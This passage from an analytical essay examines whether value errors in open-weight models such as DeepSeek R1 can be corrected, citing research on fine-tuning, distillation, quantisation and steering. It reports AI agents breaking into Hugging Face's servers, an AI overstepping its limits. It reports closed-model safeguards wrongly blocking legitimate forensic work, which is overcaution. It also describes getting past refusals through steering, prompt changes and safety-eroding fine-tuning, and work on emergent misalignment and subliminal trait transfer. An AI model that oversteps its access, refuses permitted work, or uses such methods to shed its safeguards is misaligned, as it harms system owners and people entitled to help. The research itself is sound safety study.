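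Security fixes are a useful comparison because people have more reason to install them than to switch to a newer model, and doing so takes less work. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Ollama, a program people use to run open models on their own machines. They scanned the internet daily for a year from February 2025 and found 152,137 addresses of publicly accessible Ollama servers. They then checked, for five published security flaws, how many servers running a vulnerable version moved to a fixed one. Between 0.43% and 2.90% of the addresses did so.

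Few operators upgraded a server in place, but the data probably undercount upgrades. Half of the addresses were visible for five days or fewer, which left little time to observe an upgrade, and a server that moved to a new address would count as a departure. People who leave a server open to strangers are also unlikely to be the most careful operators. The servers as a group improved mainly because old ones disappeared and new ones appeared with newer software. If models follow the same pattern, a faulty version disappears as the projects using it end, and a warning or a better version mostly affects what people choose for the next project.

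### Adding up the exposure

Exposure is the amount of use a faulty version receives after someone has found the error. Let $U$ be the number of requests a day at the moment of discovery. If the weights are public and use halves every $h$ days, the daily number after $t$ days is $U \cdot 2^{-t/h}$, and adding up all the days to come gives

$$E_{\text{open}} = \int_0^\infty U \cdot 2^{-t/h}\,dt = \frac{U h}{\ln 2}$$

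Since $\ln 2$ is about 0.69, the total equals about 1.44 half-lives of use at the original rate. If the model is hosted and its owner takes $f$ days to replace it, use continues at roughly the full rate until then and stops:

$$E_{\text{hosted}} = U f$$

In an illustration with invented numbers, a hosted model and an open model each get 1 million requests a day. The host fixes an error in 4 days, while use of the faulty open version halves every 180 days. The faulty hosted version gets 4 million requests in total, and the faulty open version gets about 260 million, or 65 times as many. The 4-day figure favors the open model in this comparison, since OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o about two days after deciding that something was wrong. The 180 days are close to the rough half-life of V3 and R1 on OpenRouter. If the half-life were a year, as Trišović's 2023 curve implies, the open version's total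 would be about 530 million. If people kept using a model for only six weeks on average, it would be 42 million, still about ten times the host's total.

A correction helps in proportion to the share of users who adopt it promptly. If half of the users switch at once and the rest leave the old version as gradually as before, the 260 million becomes 130 million. To get down to the host's 4 million, about 98.5% of users would have to switch at once. That is conceivable on OpenRouter or AI Ping, because the companies that run the models could make the change for their customers. Li and colleagues found that 23 of AI Ping's 29 providers offered V3 or R1, so decisions by those 23 would cover everyone using the models there. People with private copies would each have to decide whether to switch.

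The formula assumes that use starts to fall on the day of discovery and eventually reaches zero. Both assumptions make the open model look better. Journalists found R1's refusals within days of its release, when most of its use was still to come. Some users may also never switch. If 5% never do, they add 50,000 requests a day to the example, or about 18 million a year, for as long as they keep running the model.

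Late discovery narrows the gap between hosted and open models. The weak code in R1 went unnoticed for about eight months. At a steady 1 million requests a day, either kind of model would have received about 240 million requests in that time, bringing the totals to 244 million for the hosted model and about 500 million for the open one. The open model's total would then be about twice the hosted model's, rather than 65 times. A quick rollback helps most when someone notices the error quickly. For an error that goes unnoticed for a year, better testing before release would do more good than being able to replace the model afterwards.

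## Do fine-tuned versions inherit the error?

In the example above, all 260 million requests went to the faulty open model itself. Many people use a derivative instead, often without knowing which model it came from. If derivatives have the fault too, it affects more requests and can continue to do so after everyone has stopped using the original.

### How large the families are

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) links 1.86 million models on Hugging Face to the parents listed on their pages. One family, descended from IBM's language model Granite 3.1, has 147 members over five generations. Of Granite 3.1's 18 children, five are fine-tuned and 13 are quantised, meaning their weights are stored with fewer digits so that they run on cheaper machines. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, have children of their own.

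Many families have this shape, with one parent and a broad first generation, though some lines of descent run to nearly 40 generations. Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 fine-tuning links and about 119.8 million pairs of siblings, which are models fine-tuned from the same parent. Each pair involves two models, so the average number of siblings per fine-tuned model is

$$\frac{2 \times 119.8\text{ million}}{191{,}072} \approx 1{,}250$$

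A few very popular parent models must account for most of that average, and a fault in one of them could reach thousands of models in a single step. Tse and colleagues warn that flaws in widely used base models lead to correlated failures, since products that look independent may all be built on the same model.

Laufer and colleagues also found that the licence changed in 15% of parent-child links and the task in 23%. Siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent, so people who fine-tune the same model tend to change it in the same direction. If behaviour follows that pattern, siblings would mostly keep or lose a value error together. But the study compared entries on the models' pages, which don't show how the models behave.

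Two of the trends make an inherited fault harder to notice. Derivatives list fewer languages than their parents and shift towards English alone. The slant that CAISI measured in DeepSeek's V3.1 was more than twice as common in Chinese as in English, so someone who tests an English-only derivative in English would miss much of it. A derivative's documentation is also about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives have a page labelled as automatically generated.

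### Why further training can leave a value alone

Fine-tuning uses the same update rule as the original training, with new examples and therefore a new loss, $L_{\text{new}}$. To see what happens to a value, let $v(\theta)$ be a score for it, such as the share of answers about Taiwan that repeat the party line. After one small step of fine-tuning, the score is approximately

$$v(\theta - \eta \nabla L_{\text{new}}) \approx v(\theta) - \eta\, \nabla v \cdot \nabla L_{\text{new}}$$

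The product at the end compares the direction in weight space that raises the value score fastest with the direction that raises the new loss fastest. If the two directions are perpendicular, the product is zero and the score doesn't change. If they partly align, the step lowers the score, and if they partly oppose each other, the step raises it.

If an insurer fine-tunes R1 to sort claims, using examples that never mention Taiwan, a slanted answer about Taiwan doesn't add to the training loss. The slant may still change, because the model uses many of the same weights for both subjects, but this would be a side effect that nobody checked. The training steps also get smaller as the model learns to sort claims, because there is less loss left to remove. If the examples include good answers about Taiwan, the model can reduce its loss on them only by changing what it writes about Taiwan.

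The formula allows a value to survive fine-tuning or to change, so only experiments can show how large the side effects are. Researchers have measured them for several kinds of training data, with quite different results.

### Early tests on stereotypes

The first experiments concerned social bias in models that predate ChatGPT. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, trained a language model to be less biased, replaced its final layer, and then fine-tuned it on a new task without further steps to reduce bias. The four tasks included detecting hate speech and predicting a person's occupation from a short biography. The fine-tuned versions kept some of the reduction in bias, and Jin and colleagues called the method promising.

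Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) were less hopeful in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. They tested the "bias transfer hypothesis" that stereotypes from pretraining pass into fine-tuned versions. (Pretraining is the first and longest phase of training, on a huge body of general text.) Reducing the parent's bias did not reliably help after fine-tuning, and choosing the fine-tuning data carefully was more promising. But the parent still mattered, since simple changes to how often certain words occurred together in the fine-tuning data had no effect on a pretrained model.

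### Which phase of training sets a value

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), a more recent study of chat models, also found that the fine-tuning data had a large influence. The researchers started with four pretrained models from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families, which had between 3 and 8 billion weights and had not yet been trained to follow instructions. They fine-tuned each on two public collections: WildChat, which contains real conversations between people and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and Alpaca, which contains tasks and answers written by a language model.

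At regular intervals, the researchers asked each model 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 contested topics such as immigration and abortion, and collected five answers to each. GPT-4o then classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92%.

Neither WildChat nor Alpaca was built to teach opinions about immigration, but fine-tuning on either one changed the smallest Llama model's answers on the subject. WildChat raised the share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points, with the share close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Alpaca left the share of neutral answers almost unchanged and raised the share of supportive ones by 15 points. The models picked up the balance of opinion in their training data: about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and 67% of those in Alpaca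 were supportive.

Developers usually follow this phase with preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of answers to favour the better one in each. Bhatia and colleagues tried three common methods with two popular sets of pairs and concluded that the models' values hardly moved. They attribute this to the data, since the two answers in a pair mostly took the same stance and differed in style. But some of their results show larger shifts. On climate change, one method raised supportive answers by 20 points and another by 27, which is about 70% of the WildChat shift that they call large.

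They then wrote pairs of answers that did differ in stance, for 9,453 prompts. The training method DPO now raised support for immigration by 53 points when the supportive answer was marked as better. When the opposing answer was marked as better, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposing it, because the model had rarely opposed immigration before. Another method, PPO, changed the share of supportive answers by at most 2 points, since it penalises the model for moving away from its starting point.

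Most people who make a derivative start with a model that already has values, so their situation is closer to the second phase than to the first. If they train R1 on examples that don't contrast its slant with an alternative, the derivative will probably keep much of the slant. If they train it on a large and varied set of conversations, it will probably take on the stances of whatever model or people wrote them. This last prediction is an extrapolation, because Bhatia and colleagues ran supervised fine-tuning only on fresh pretrained models and did not measure how quickly it replaces values set by an earlier round. They also treat values as stances on contested topics, a definition that fits R1's political answers well but hardly covers the weaker code it writes for Tibetan customers.

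### Drift back towards pretraining

An error may also come from the pretraining text. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that such a tendency should last longer than one from a later phase, simply because far more data produced it. They compare a trained model to two springs joined end to end. If someone pulls on the pair, the softer spring stretches more. Let $|D_1|$ be the amount of pretraining data and $|D_2|$ the much smaller amount of data that taught the model how to behave. When someone trains the model on a little new data, its fit to the two older sets worsens by $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$, and roughly

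$$|D_1|\,\Delta_1 = |D_2|\,\Delta_2$$

With 1,000 times as much pretraining data, the model would lose what it learned later 1,000 times as fast. The proof covers an idealised model that learns all the data sets together and assumes a particular distribution for them. In practice, developers train on one data set after another, so the ratio is a guide to the direction of the effect, not its size.

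Ji and colleagues looked for the effect by training two models, Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B, on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive film reviews and then on a smaller number of negative ones. The models trained on more positive reviews wrote more positive text at first, but their scores for positivity then fell faster and ended lower. The decline was steep at first and then slowed, which Ji and colleagues take as a sign that the models were by then near their pretraining behaviour. They saw the same pattern when they measured the safety of answers. The initial decline was faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

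They also saved models at three points during fine-tuning and compared how hard it was to train forward to a later point and back to an earlier one. Training back gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though in one the losses were nearly equal, at 0.1719 and 0.1721. The two directions used different text, so some of the difference may be because the earlier model's text was easier to predict. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) applies the same theory to individual training examples.

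If Ji and colleagues are right, a stereotype that the model absorbed from internet text in pretraining should outlast most fine-tuning and might even come back after someone trained it away. An error from a later phase of training should be easier to remove. R1's political slant looks like it came from a later phase, since Chinese rules gave DeepSeek a reason to add it. But the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency reported that developers had trouble removing the official line from Chinese models. Perhaps the pretraining text leaned that way as well, or perhaps the theory doesn't apply well to political opinions. The theory's evidence comes from the tone of film reviews and from safety scores, and in both cases the second round of training pushed directly against the first, which few people do when they adapt a model to their own work.

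### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In distillation, a new model, called the student, learns from another, called the teacher. A developer who wants R1's skill in mathematics could train a student on R1's mathematical answers after deleting any that mention China. This would seem to keep R1's political slant out of the student.

A 2025 experiment by Alex Cloud and colleagues, *Subliminal Learning*, made this less obvious. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), Cloud's team told a teacher model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every output that contained anything except numbers and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student became more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. The effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and less consistent in open models.

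According to Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Cloud and colleagues did not find the effect between models that began from different random weights, and their theory gives a reason. A simplified version of the argument runs as follows. Let the student start from weights $\theta_0$, and let the teacher be the same model after a small change $\Delta$, so that its weights are $\theta_0 + \Delta$. The student learns to imitate the teacher's output on some input. If $J$ is the matrix that records how the output on that input responds to each weight, one training step changes the student's weights by about $\eta J^{\top} J \Delta$. To see whether this step goes in the teacher's direction, multiply it by $\Delta$:

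$$\Delta \cdot \left(\eta J^{\top} J \Delta\right) = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A square is never negative, so the student doesn't move away from the teacher and usually moves slightly closer, whatever the input is about. If the student starts from different weights, $\Delta$ no longer describes the difference between the two models, and the argument fails.

The effect can be too small to matter. Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment on open models with adapters of different sizes (the number $r$ in the LoRA formula). The effect was strongest at medium sizes and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instruction that preceded the conversation. In one test, a model trained on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, compared with 8.9% before training. Without that instruction, the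 figure was 12.9%. They saw no effect in Llama 3.1.

Tang and colleagues got a different result with much smaller models of 160 million weights, where the preference passed from teacher to student even when they trained every weight. It also passed between models with different starting weights, but usually much more weakly. When teacher and student shared a base model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference for the chosen animal than any control student, and the median gain among these students was 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of pretraining text differed, 19% of students did so, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Some of the strongest transfers between unrelated models came after very long training, which also damaged the student's general language ability.

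Filtering does little against this because individual examples may show no sign of it. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, students of the small model still picked up 40 to 92% of the original effect. Students in a second family of models picked up only 5 to 36%, so the order of the numbers must matter there. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar transfer in models that process images, and the effect grew stronger as the student trained on more of the teacher's data.

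A newer method of distillation may matter more in practice. The student writes the text itself, and the teacher supplies its probability for every possible next word, which the student learns to match. With this method, Tang and colleagues found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage. However, these data are more closely related to the transferred trait than the lists of numbers were, because the teacher's probabilities include those for animal names. The transfer shrank sharply when the researchers left these out. The smallest model also learned little from larger teachers, and developers usually distil from large models to small ones.

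These experiments concern favourite animals, trees and colours. They show that a quirk such as a preference for wolves can get past a filter, but it is uncertain whether a tendency to treat some customers worse would too. A hidden channel is also unnecessary to explain the bias in the distilled R1 that CrowdStrike tested, because the smaller model could have learned it from visibly slanted answers in its training data.

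### When fine-tuning changes more than anyone intended

So far the evidence suggests that values often survive training on other subjects. Refusals are the best-known exception. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, 2023) found that harmless, widely used data sets weakened a model's trained refusals, though less than harmful data did. Tse and colleagues still listed this among the accident risks of open models in 2026. Qi's finding fits Ji and colleagues' theory that a model learns to refuse from a small amount of data and can lose that behavior after training on a small amount of other data.

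This fragility could help correct a value error. R1 often refused to write code for Falun Gong, and if that behaviour is as fragile as a safety refusal, a company that fine-tunes R1 on ordinary programming tasks might remove much of it without knowing it was there. That is a guess, since the 2023 study concerned refusals that the developer wanted. R1 also answered most of the sensitive prompts that Naseh and colleagues collected with a stock statement instead of refusing, and the research on refusals doesn't show that fine-tuning removes a habit of giving false answers as easily.

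A second line of research shows that narrow training can change a model's general behaviour. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that models trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, could behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. According to Nief and colleagues, Turner and colleagues reproduced the effect across several model families, sizes and training methods. The change need not be harmful. In a related experiment, some models trained on outdated bird names from a nineteenth-century book began to write as if they lived in that century. In the formula for $v$, the product expected to be close to zero was large.

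But the damage is uneven, and the parent model partly determines where it appears. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes while producing an answer. A question's activations before the narrow training helped predict how badly the model would answer it afterwards. The training also changed activations in similar ways for the training examples and for unrelated test questions, which may be why the effect spreads.

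A derivative can have a value error that its parent never had, and two derivatives of the same parent may go wrong on similar questions because they inherited the same weak points. A fault that appears only in the derivative may therefore still come partly from the parent.

### Which errors survive

A quantised copy should keep nearly all of its parent's values, because quantisation is meant to shrink the file without changing the model's behaviour. None of these studies measured this directly, but 13 of the 18 first-generation versions of IBM's Granite model are quantised copies, so quantisation may be the most common way for an error to reach new users.

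Fine-tuning on a narrow task probably leaves most errors in place outside that task. This often does little harm, because a model used to sort claims is rarely asked about Taiwan. The harm is greater when an error depends on a detail that real requests include but the training examples lack. Suppose a software company fine-tunes R1 on its own code. The model's code may improve for everyone. But if no example mentions a customer in Tibet, the training does nothing to close the gap CrowdStrike reported between code written for that customer and code written for others. Tibetan customers would encounter this gap because they would use the product to write code. The company's tests would probably miss it too, because they would also lack examples that mention Tibet.

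Fine-tuning on broad conversational data is more likely to overwrite an error, at least one that consists of stances, tone or refusals, but it may introduce other faults. Models trained on WildChat moved towards neutral answers, probably because the GPT-3.5 responses in that dataset tended to avoid taking sides. Neutrality is appropriate for a question about the right level of immigration, but a derivative of R1 that became neutral about whether soldiers killed protesters near Tiananmen Square in 1989 would still be giving a bad answer.

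Fine-tuning is probably least likely to accidentally remove stereotypes and other tendencies from pretraining. Steed and colleagues found that the parent model still had an influence after fine-tuning, and the argument about data volume also supports this. Distillation onto a different base model should transfer less of the error, unless the teacher's answers show it openly or the student learns from the teacher's full probabilities.

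Most of this evidence concerns refusals, opinions and quirks. The closest thing to a value in the fuller sense, a tendency that holds across many situations, is the broad bad conduct that Betley and colleagues observed. Fine-tuning created that tendency, so the finding does not show whether a broad tendency already in the parent model, such as R1's apparent bias against certain groups, would survive the same kind of training.

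A direct test would put the same questions to a published model and to its derivatives. CrowdStrike did this for one distilled version of R1. Bhatia and colleagues asked 550 questions and collected five answers to each, or 2,750 answers per model. Testing a hundred derivatives at that scale would take 275,000 answers, which is well within the budget of a university group. The test should cover fine-tuned, quantised and distilled versions separately, and its questions should include customers or subjects that the makers of the derivatives are unlikely to have thought of.

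## Can the people who hold the copies correct it?

The strongest objection to calling a published model uncorrectable is that anyone who holds a copy can correct it, even though the developer no longer can. A university group could test and retrain a hundred derivatives of R1 without asking DeepSeek, whereas a customer of a hosted model can only complain to the owner or leave.

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026. When the company tried to reverse engineer the attack, safeguards on closed models such as Claude Opus misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The company turned to open-weight models to help with the investigation.

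More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers in a July 2026 letter not to prohibit open weights, arguing that open models "allow vulnerabilities to be discovered and remediated". Tse and colleagues add that outsiders can check an open model for bias and compare the developer's claims with how it behaves. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, replied to the letter a few days later. He disagreed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thought the opposite at least as likely. Both sides have a commercial stake, since NVIDIA sells chips that open models run on and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. R1 provides better evidence than either side's argument because someone has tried to repair it.

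### R1 1776

Perplexity wanted to use R1 in its products, but eWeek quotes its team as saying that they could not use the model's reasoning without first reducing its bias and censorship. Perplexity retrained the model, and OpenRouter's *R1 1776* (2025) dates the new version's release to 19 February 2025, a month after R1 came out. Perplexity needed no permission from DeepSeek, which had published R1 under a licence that allows almost any use.

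*DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* reports that human experts listed about 300 topics that China censors. Perplexity built a classifier, a program that recognises text on those topics in several languages, and used it to pick out 40,000 prompts. It then fine-tuned R1 on these prompts paired with curated answers. Ordinary fine-tuning can leave a slant in place because none of the examples deal with the slanted topics, but all of these examples did.

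The model also had less to learn than the number of examples suggests. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) found in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* that a smaller R1 could give a detailed account of the 1989 protests once they got past its refusal. So Perplexity mostly had to train the model to use facts it already had. Correcting an error that comes from missing or false knowledge would presumably take more work.

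The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that Perplexity did not disclose where the new answers came from. Within days of the release, Hugging Face user Jefeng asked for the data in *Are you considering open-sourcing the training data?* Anyone can download R1 1776, but without the data nobody outside Perplexity can check the answers it learned from or repeat the repair on another model.

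Perplexity wrote the test for its own model, chose the judges and had a commercial interest in the result. Its model page, *R1 1776*, describes a set of more than 1,000 examples in several languages, on which human annotators and language models judged how likely the model was to evade a question or give a sanitised reply. The page calls the model "unbiased, accurate, and factual" and reports that its mathematics and reasoning were on a par with R1's.

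### What outsiders found

Naseh and colleagues ran all 10,030 of their prompts through R1 1776 and found no refusals or stock statements. They had kept only prompts on which R1 failed, so the repair cut the failure rate on them from 100% to zero.

They then drew 600 prompts and compared the accuracy of R1 1776's answers with that of the original R1's, which they had elicited by changing the prompt. Two OpenAI models judged which answer in each pair was more accurate. GPT-4.1 chose the original's answer in 58.17% of pairs and o3 in 62.5%. With 600 pairs, even the smaller figure is about four standard errors from an even split, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

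In the one example that Naseh and colleagues print, R1 1776 called the dissident Qin Yongmin a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a 2008 manifesto for constitutional democracy. According to GPT-4.1 he was neither, though he did sign the charter. Both mistakes exaggerate his prominence as an opponent of the party. We would expect such mistakes if the 40,000 training examples had all pushed in the same direction, but one case can't establish that explanation. Naseh and colleagues also had a reason to favour this result, since they were comparing R1 1776 with their own method. Language models are also fallible judges of Chinese history.

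Rager and colleagues tested a smaller R1 1776 with 70 billion weights. They got the model to name subjects it avoids, used each new subject to find more, and then checked whether it refused by making six requests per subject. Most audits instead ask a fixed list of questions. At full precision, the repaired model showed none of R1's refusals on Chinese politics, but a copy quantised to 8 bits per weight refused requests on ten groups of topics, including human rights and Taiwan.

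Perplexity's paying customers were using the quantised copy. One of its engineers confirmed this to Rager and colleagues and said that the company had evaluated the full-precision version. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025, seven weeks after release. Naseh and colleagues also used Perplexity's service but saw no refusals, probably because they queried the larger model or ran their queries after the fix.

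A quantised copy should keep its parent's values, but this one went back to its grandparent's. The way rounding works suggests why. Quantisation replaces each weight $w$ with the nearest multiple of some step $s$:

$$Q(w) = s \cdot \text{round}(w/s)$$

If retraining moves a weight by a small amount $\delta$, the old and new values round to different numbers with a probability of about $|\delta|/s$, where $s$ is the quantisation step. If $\delta$ is a fiftieth of $s$, 98% of the weights end up exactly where the quantised original would have them, and the other 2% move by a whole step. The correction therefore survives on average, but only roughly. A model that has only just learned to prefer answering over refusing could go back to refusing. This explanation is an inference. If it is right, small corrections are more fragile than large ones.

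Perplexity's page for the full-size R1 1776 lists 12 quantised versions. Someone would have to test each one to find out whether any of them has changed in the same way.

### Adapters, steering and prompts

An adapter is the small file of extra weights that a developer might publish as a patch. Outsiders can train one too, with much less hardware than they would need to retrain the whole model. R1 has 671 billion weights at two bytes each, or about 1.3 terabytes. Ordinary training also stores a gradient and usually two running averages for every weight, which brings the total to at least 5.4 terabytes, or 68 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Adapter training stores these extra values only for the adapter's own weights, which are less than 1% as many, so it needs about 1.4 terabytes, or 18 processors. Training an adapter for a 70-billion-weight model would take two processors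 by the same calculation.

Nief and colleagues' wolf experiment shows that an adapter can carry something like a value, though most of the effect disappeared when they left out the instruction that had preceded each training example. They were studying how a preference spreads by accident, whereas a deliberate repair would use examples on the subject itself. Still, anyone who publishes a corrective adapter should test it under instructions other than those used in training.

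Steering doesn't train anything. It changes the model's activations while it writes an answer. *Steering the CensorShip* (2025) starts by scoring how strongly the model refuses each of a set of prompts, and sorts the prompts into those it refuses and those it answers. The difference between the model's activations on the two groups gives a direction $v$ that runs from answering to refusing. When the model is in use, a program then shifts the activations $h$ at the chosen layer:

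$$h' = h - \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ moves the model towards answering and a negative one towards refusing. The paper reports effective control over the level of censorship in models trained to follow instructions.

The method assumes that censorship lies along a single line between refusing and complying. But on Naseh and colleagues' prompts, R1 rarely refused outright and nearly always gave a fluent stock statement instead. Shifting the model away from refusal won't necessarily turn a false statement into a true one. The correction also exists only in the program that runs the model, so anyone who receives the weights without that program gets the original behaviour.

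Changing the prompt takes even less work. Naseh and colleagues' change led R1 to reason before answering, and it then answered 97.86% of the 10,030 prompts with no retraining. For R1's political slant, this method may even be better than R1 1776, if the two judges were right about accuracy. It works because R1 already had the facts and the user knew which subjects to distrust it on.

### Noticing the error

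Open weights helped outsiders find R1's faults, since they could run the model without DeepSeek's filter. Rager and colleagues could use their method on one closed model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, but note that OpenAI, Google and xAI don't offer the feature the method needs. On Tulu 3, an open model whose developers have published the list of topics it should refuse, the method found 30 of the 36. The method looks only for refusals, so it would miss a model that answers everything with a slant.

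Other tools look for false answers. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge* reports that lies in censored models are easy to detect, either by asking the model to classify its own answers or by applying a simple classifier to its activations. The classifier requires access to the weights. Both methods only check answers to questions that someone has thought to ask.

R1's weaker code for certain customers shows how much depends on that list. Perplexity collected its 40,000 prompts in early 2025, before CrowdStrike's finding became public that September. None of the tests of R1 1776 described above covered code written for Tibetan customers. If the political training caused the weak code, retraining on political questions might have reduced it, but a developer who chose R1 1776 because Perplexity had removed the bias would have no way to tell whether it did.

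Many users will never see R1's well-known censorship. Naseh and colleagues had R1 summarise and translate 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet, along with 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects, and found no censorship. A news agency that uses R1 only to translate would have no reason to look for a fix and no great need of one.

### Paying for the repair

Naseh and colleagues say academic researchers lack the resources to retrain a model with around 700 billion weights. Tse and colleagues, writing about misuse, find it reassuring that few people can afford to fine-tune the largest models, but the same cost also keeps well-meaning people from doing so.

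So a company will usually do the repair, and will choose the errors that cost it money. Perplexity needed a version of R1 that American customers would accept. A company is less likely to pay to fix the code R1 writes for Uyghur organisations, which are few and mostly don't know they have a problem. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) proposes that the American government promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose open models meet set standards of performance and safety. The proposal is for new models, but a much smaller fund of that kind could pay for repairs that no company would finance.

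Anyone who corrects a model also has to redo the work when its developer releases an update without the correction. DeepSeek did not adopt Perplexity's correction, and its own update, R1-0528, made the slant worse. Users then had to choose between the newer model and the corrected one, unless someone repeated the correction on R1-0528.

### Getting people to use it

Perplexity's page showed 57,030 downloads of R1 1776 in one month in late 2025. An undated DeepSeek listing shows 1.21 million for the original R1. If the two counts are from roughly the same time, R1 1776 had about 4.5% of the two models' combined downloads. Hugging Face counted it as one of 285 fine-tuned versions of R1, so people looking for an improved R1 had many other options.

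OpenRouter's *DeepSeek* (2025) shows the original R1 still taking in about 33 million tokens (short pieces of text) a day in early 2026. R1 1776 no longer has a price on that marketplace, though several of Perplexity's newer models do, which suggests that nobody there still serves it. These figures leave out people who used the repaired model without choosing it. OpenRouter describes Sonar Reasoning, one of Perplexity's own services, as uncensored and based on R1. Like the owner of a hosted model, Perplexity could fix the quantisation problem for all of that service's customers at once.

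Staff at a research computing cluster at the University of Massachusetts quickly added a corrected model but kept the original. UMass Unity's *DeepSeek* lists R1 and its smaller versions, downloaded on 10 February 2025. UMass Unity's *Perplexity AI* lists the smaller R1 1776, which the cluster added 16 days later in a separate folder. A researcher who opens the DeepSeek folder still gets the uncorrected model.

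Microsoft and NVIDIA, which both signed the July letter, issued joint guidance in October 2026 for companies that use open-weight models. According to Help Net Security's summary, *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, a company may have to supply the safeguards that the provider would run for a closed model. It should watch for new variants, changes to the repositories and newly reported flaws. Because retrained weights may arrive late, it should also keep controls that it can update quickly, such as input filters and output checks. A bank can do this, but a small charity running R1 on a rented server probably can't. The charity is also no better placed than Perplexity's customers were in March 2025 to notice that its copy has lost a correction.

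Tse and colleagues cite Bengio and colleagues as accepting that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk. That judgement covers much more than repair, including research, privacy and competition. Openness lets people who hold copies of a model try to correct it, but many of them don't know that it needs correcting or can't do the work.

### Whose correction?

In a post titled *The model's output remains censored by CCP when using Chinese for dialogue* on the discussion page for R1 1776, the user iliang shared the model's answer to a Chinese-language question about whether Taiwan is a country. The answer was that Taiwan has always been an inalienable part of China. Another user saw nothing obviously wrong with this and quoted the joint communiqués that the United States and China issued in 1972, 1979 and 1982.

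The objection is partly fair, since most governments don't recognise Taiwan as a state, and an honest answer has to include that. But in the 1979 text the American government only "acknowledges the Chinese position". R1 1776's answer also uses "we" to express a firm belief that complete reunification is inevitable, and its intermediate reasoning includes a plan to be unbiased while keeping to the Chinese government's position. So some of the slant seems to have survived, at least in Chinese.

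The two users could argue about this in public, with the model's reasoning in front of them, and either could have retrained the model to suit their view. With a hosted model, the owner would have decided for everyone, perhaps wrongly. Naseh and colleagues measured neutrality by closeness to OpenAI's o3-mini-high. By that measure, the original R1, once induced to answer, was more neutral than R1 1776 in 69.83% of cases. Perplexity's experts and a Chinese regulator would presumably each have chosen a different measure.

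The same access lets other people remove good behaviour from a model, and they may also call the result a correction. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to "establish provenance before behavior", which means using a cryptographic signature to confirm that a file is the one its publisher released. A signature can prove that a copy of R1 1776 came from Perplexity, but to find out whether its answers are better than DeepSeek's, a user would have to check them against sources that neither company controls.

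## Can good values be made to last without making bad ones last too?

Perplexity's correction of R1 failed in a compressed copy, and harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. A developer may therefore try to train good values in so firmly that later changes don't remove them. It can choose the pretraining text carefully, shape the model's character in the last phase of training, or train the model to resist modification. Each method has had some success, but each could also make a bad value last.

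### Leaving knowledge out

The clearest success concerns knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to build a model with ordinary knowledge of biology but little that would help someone make a biological weapon. They used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 scientific documents, then searched the pretraining text for those terms. They kept the more than 90% of pretraining documents that contained too few of the terms to raise concern. In the full version of the filter, a small classifier then determined which of the remaining documents to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power that training required.

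Researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. A stricter filter, which did not use the classifier, removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder of two tests of the removed subject, and they lost no measurable skill outside biology.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text. The missing knowledge did not return, whereas a leading safeguard from post-training (the phases after pretraining) soon stopped working. The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on the removed subject, more than ten times as much as the post-training safeguards did. However, the filtered models could still use the information if someone put it in the prompt. Filtering also only raises the amount of training needed to restore the knowledge, since Casper and colleagues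 point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard.

### Why tendencies are different

Casper and colleagues conclude from this and similar work that the effects of filtering last when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it targets a simple tendency, such as toxic language or the refusal of harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that this is because a scientific fact is precise and comes from a small number of documents, so a model that never saw them can't easily reconstruct it. They suggest that a tendency doesn't depend on any particular fact, since a model can, for example, insult people with words it learned from polite text.

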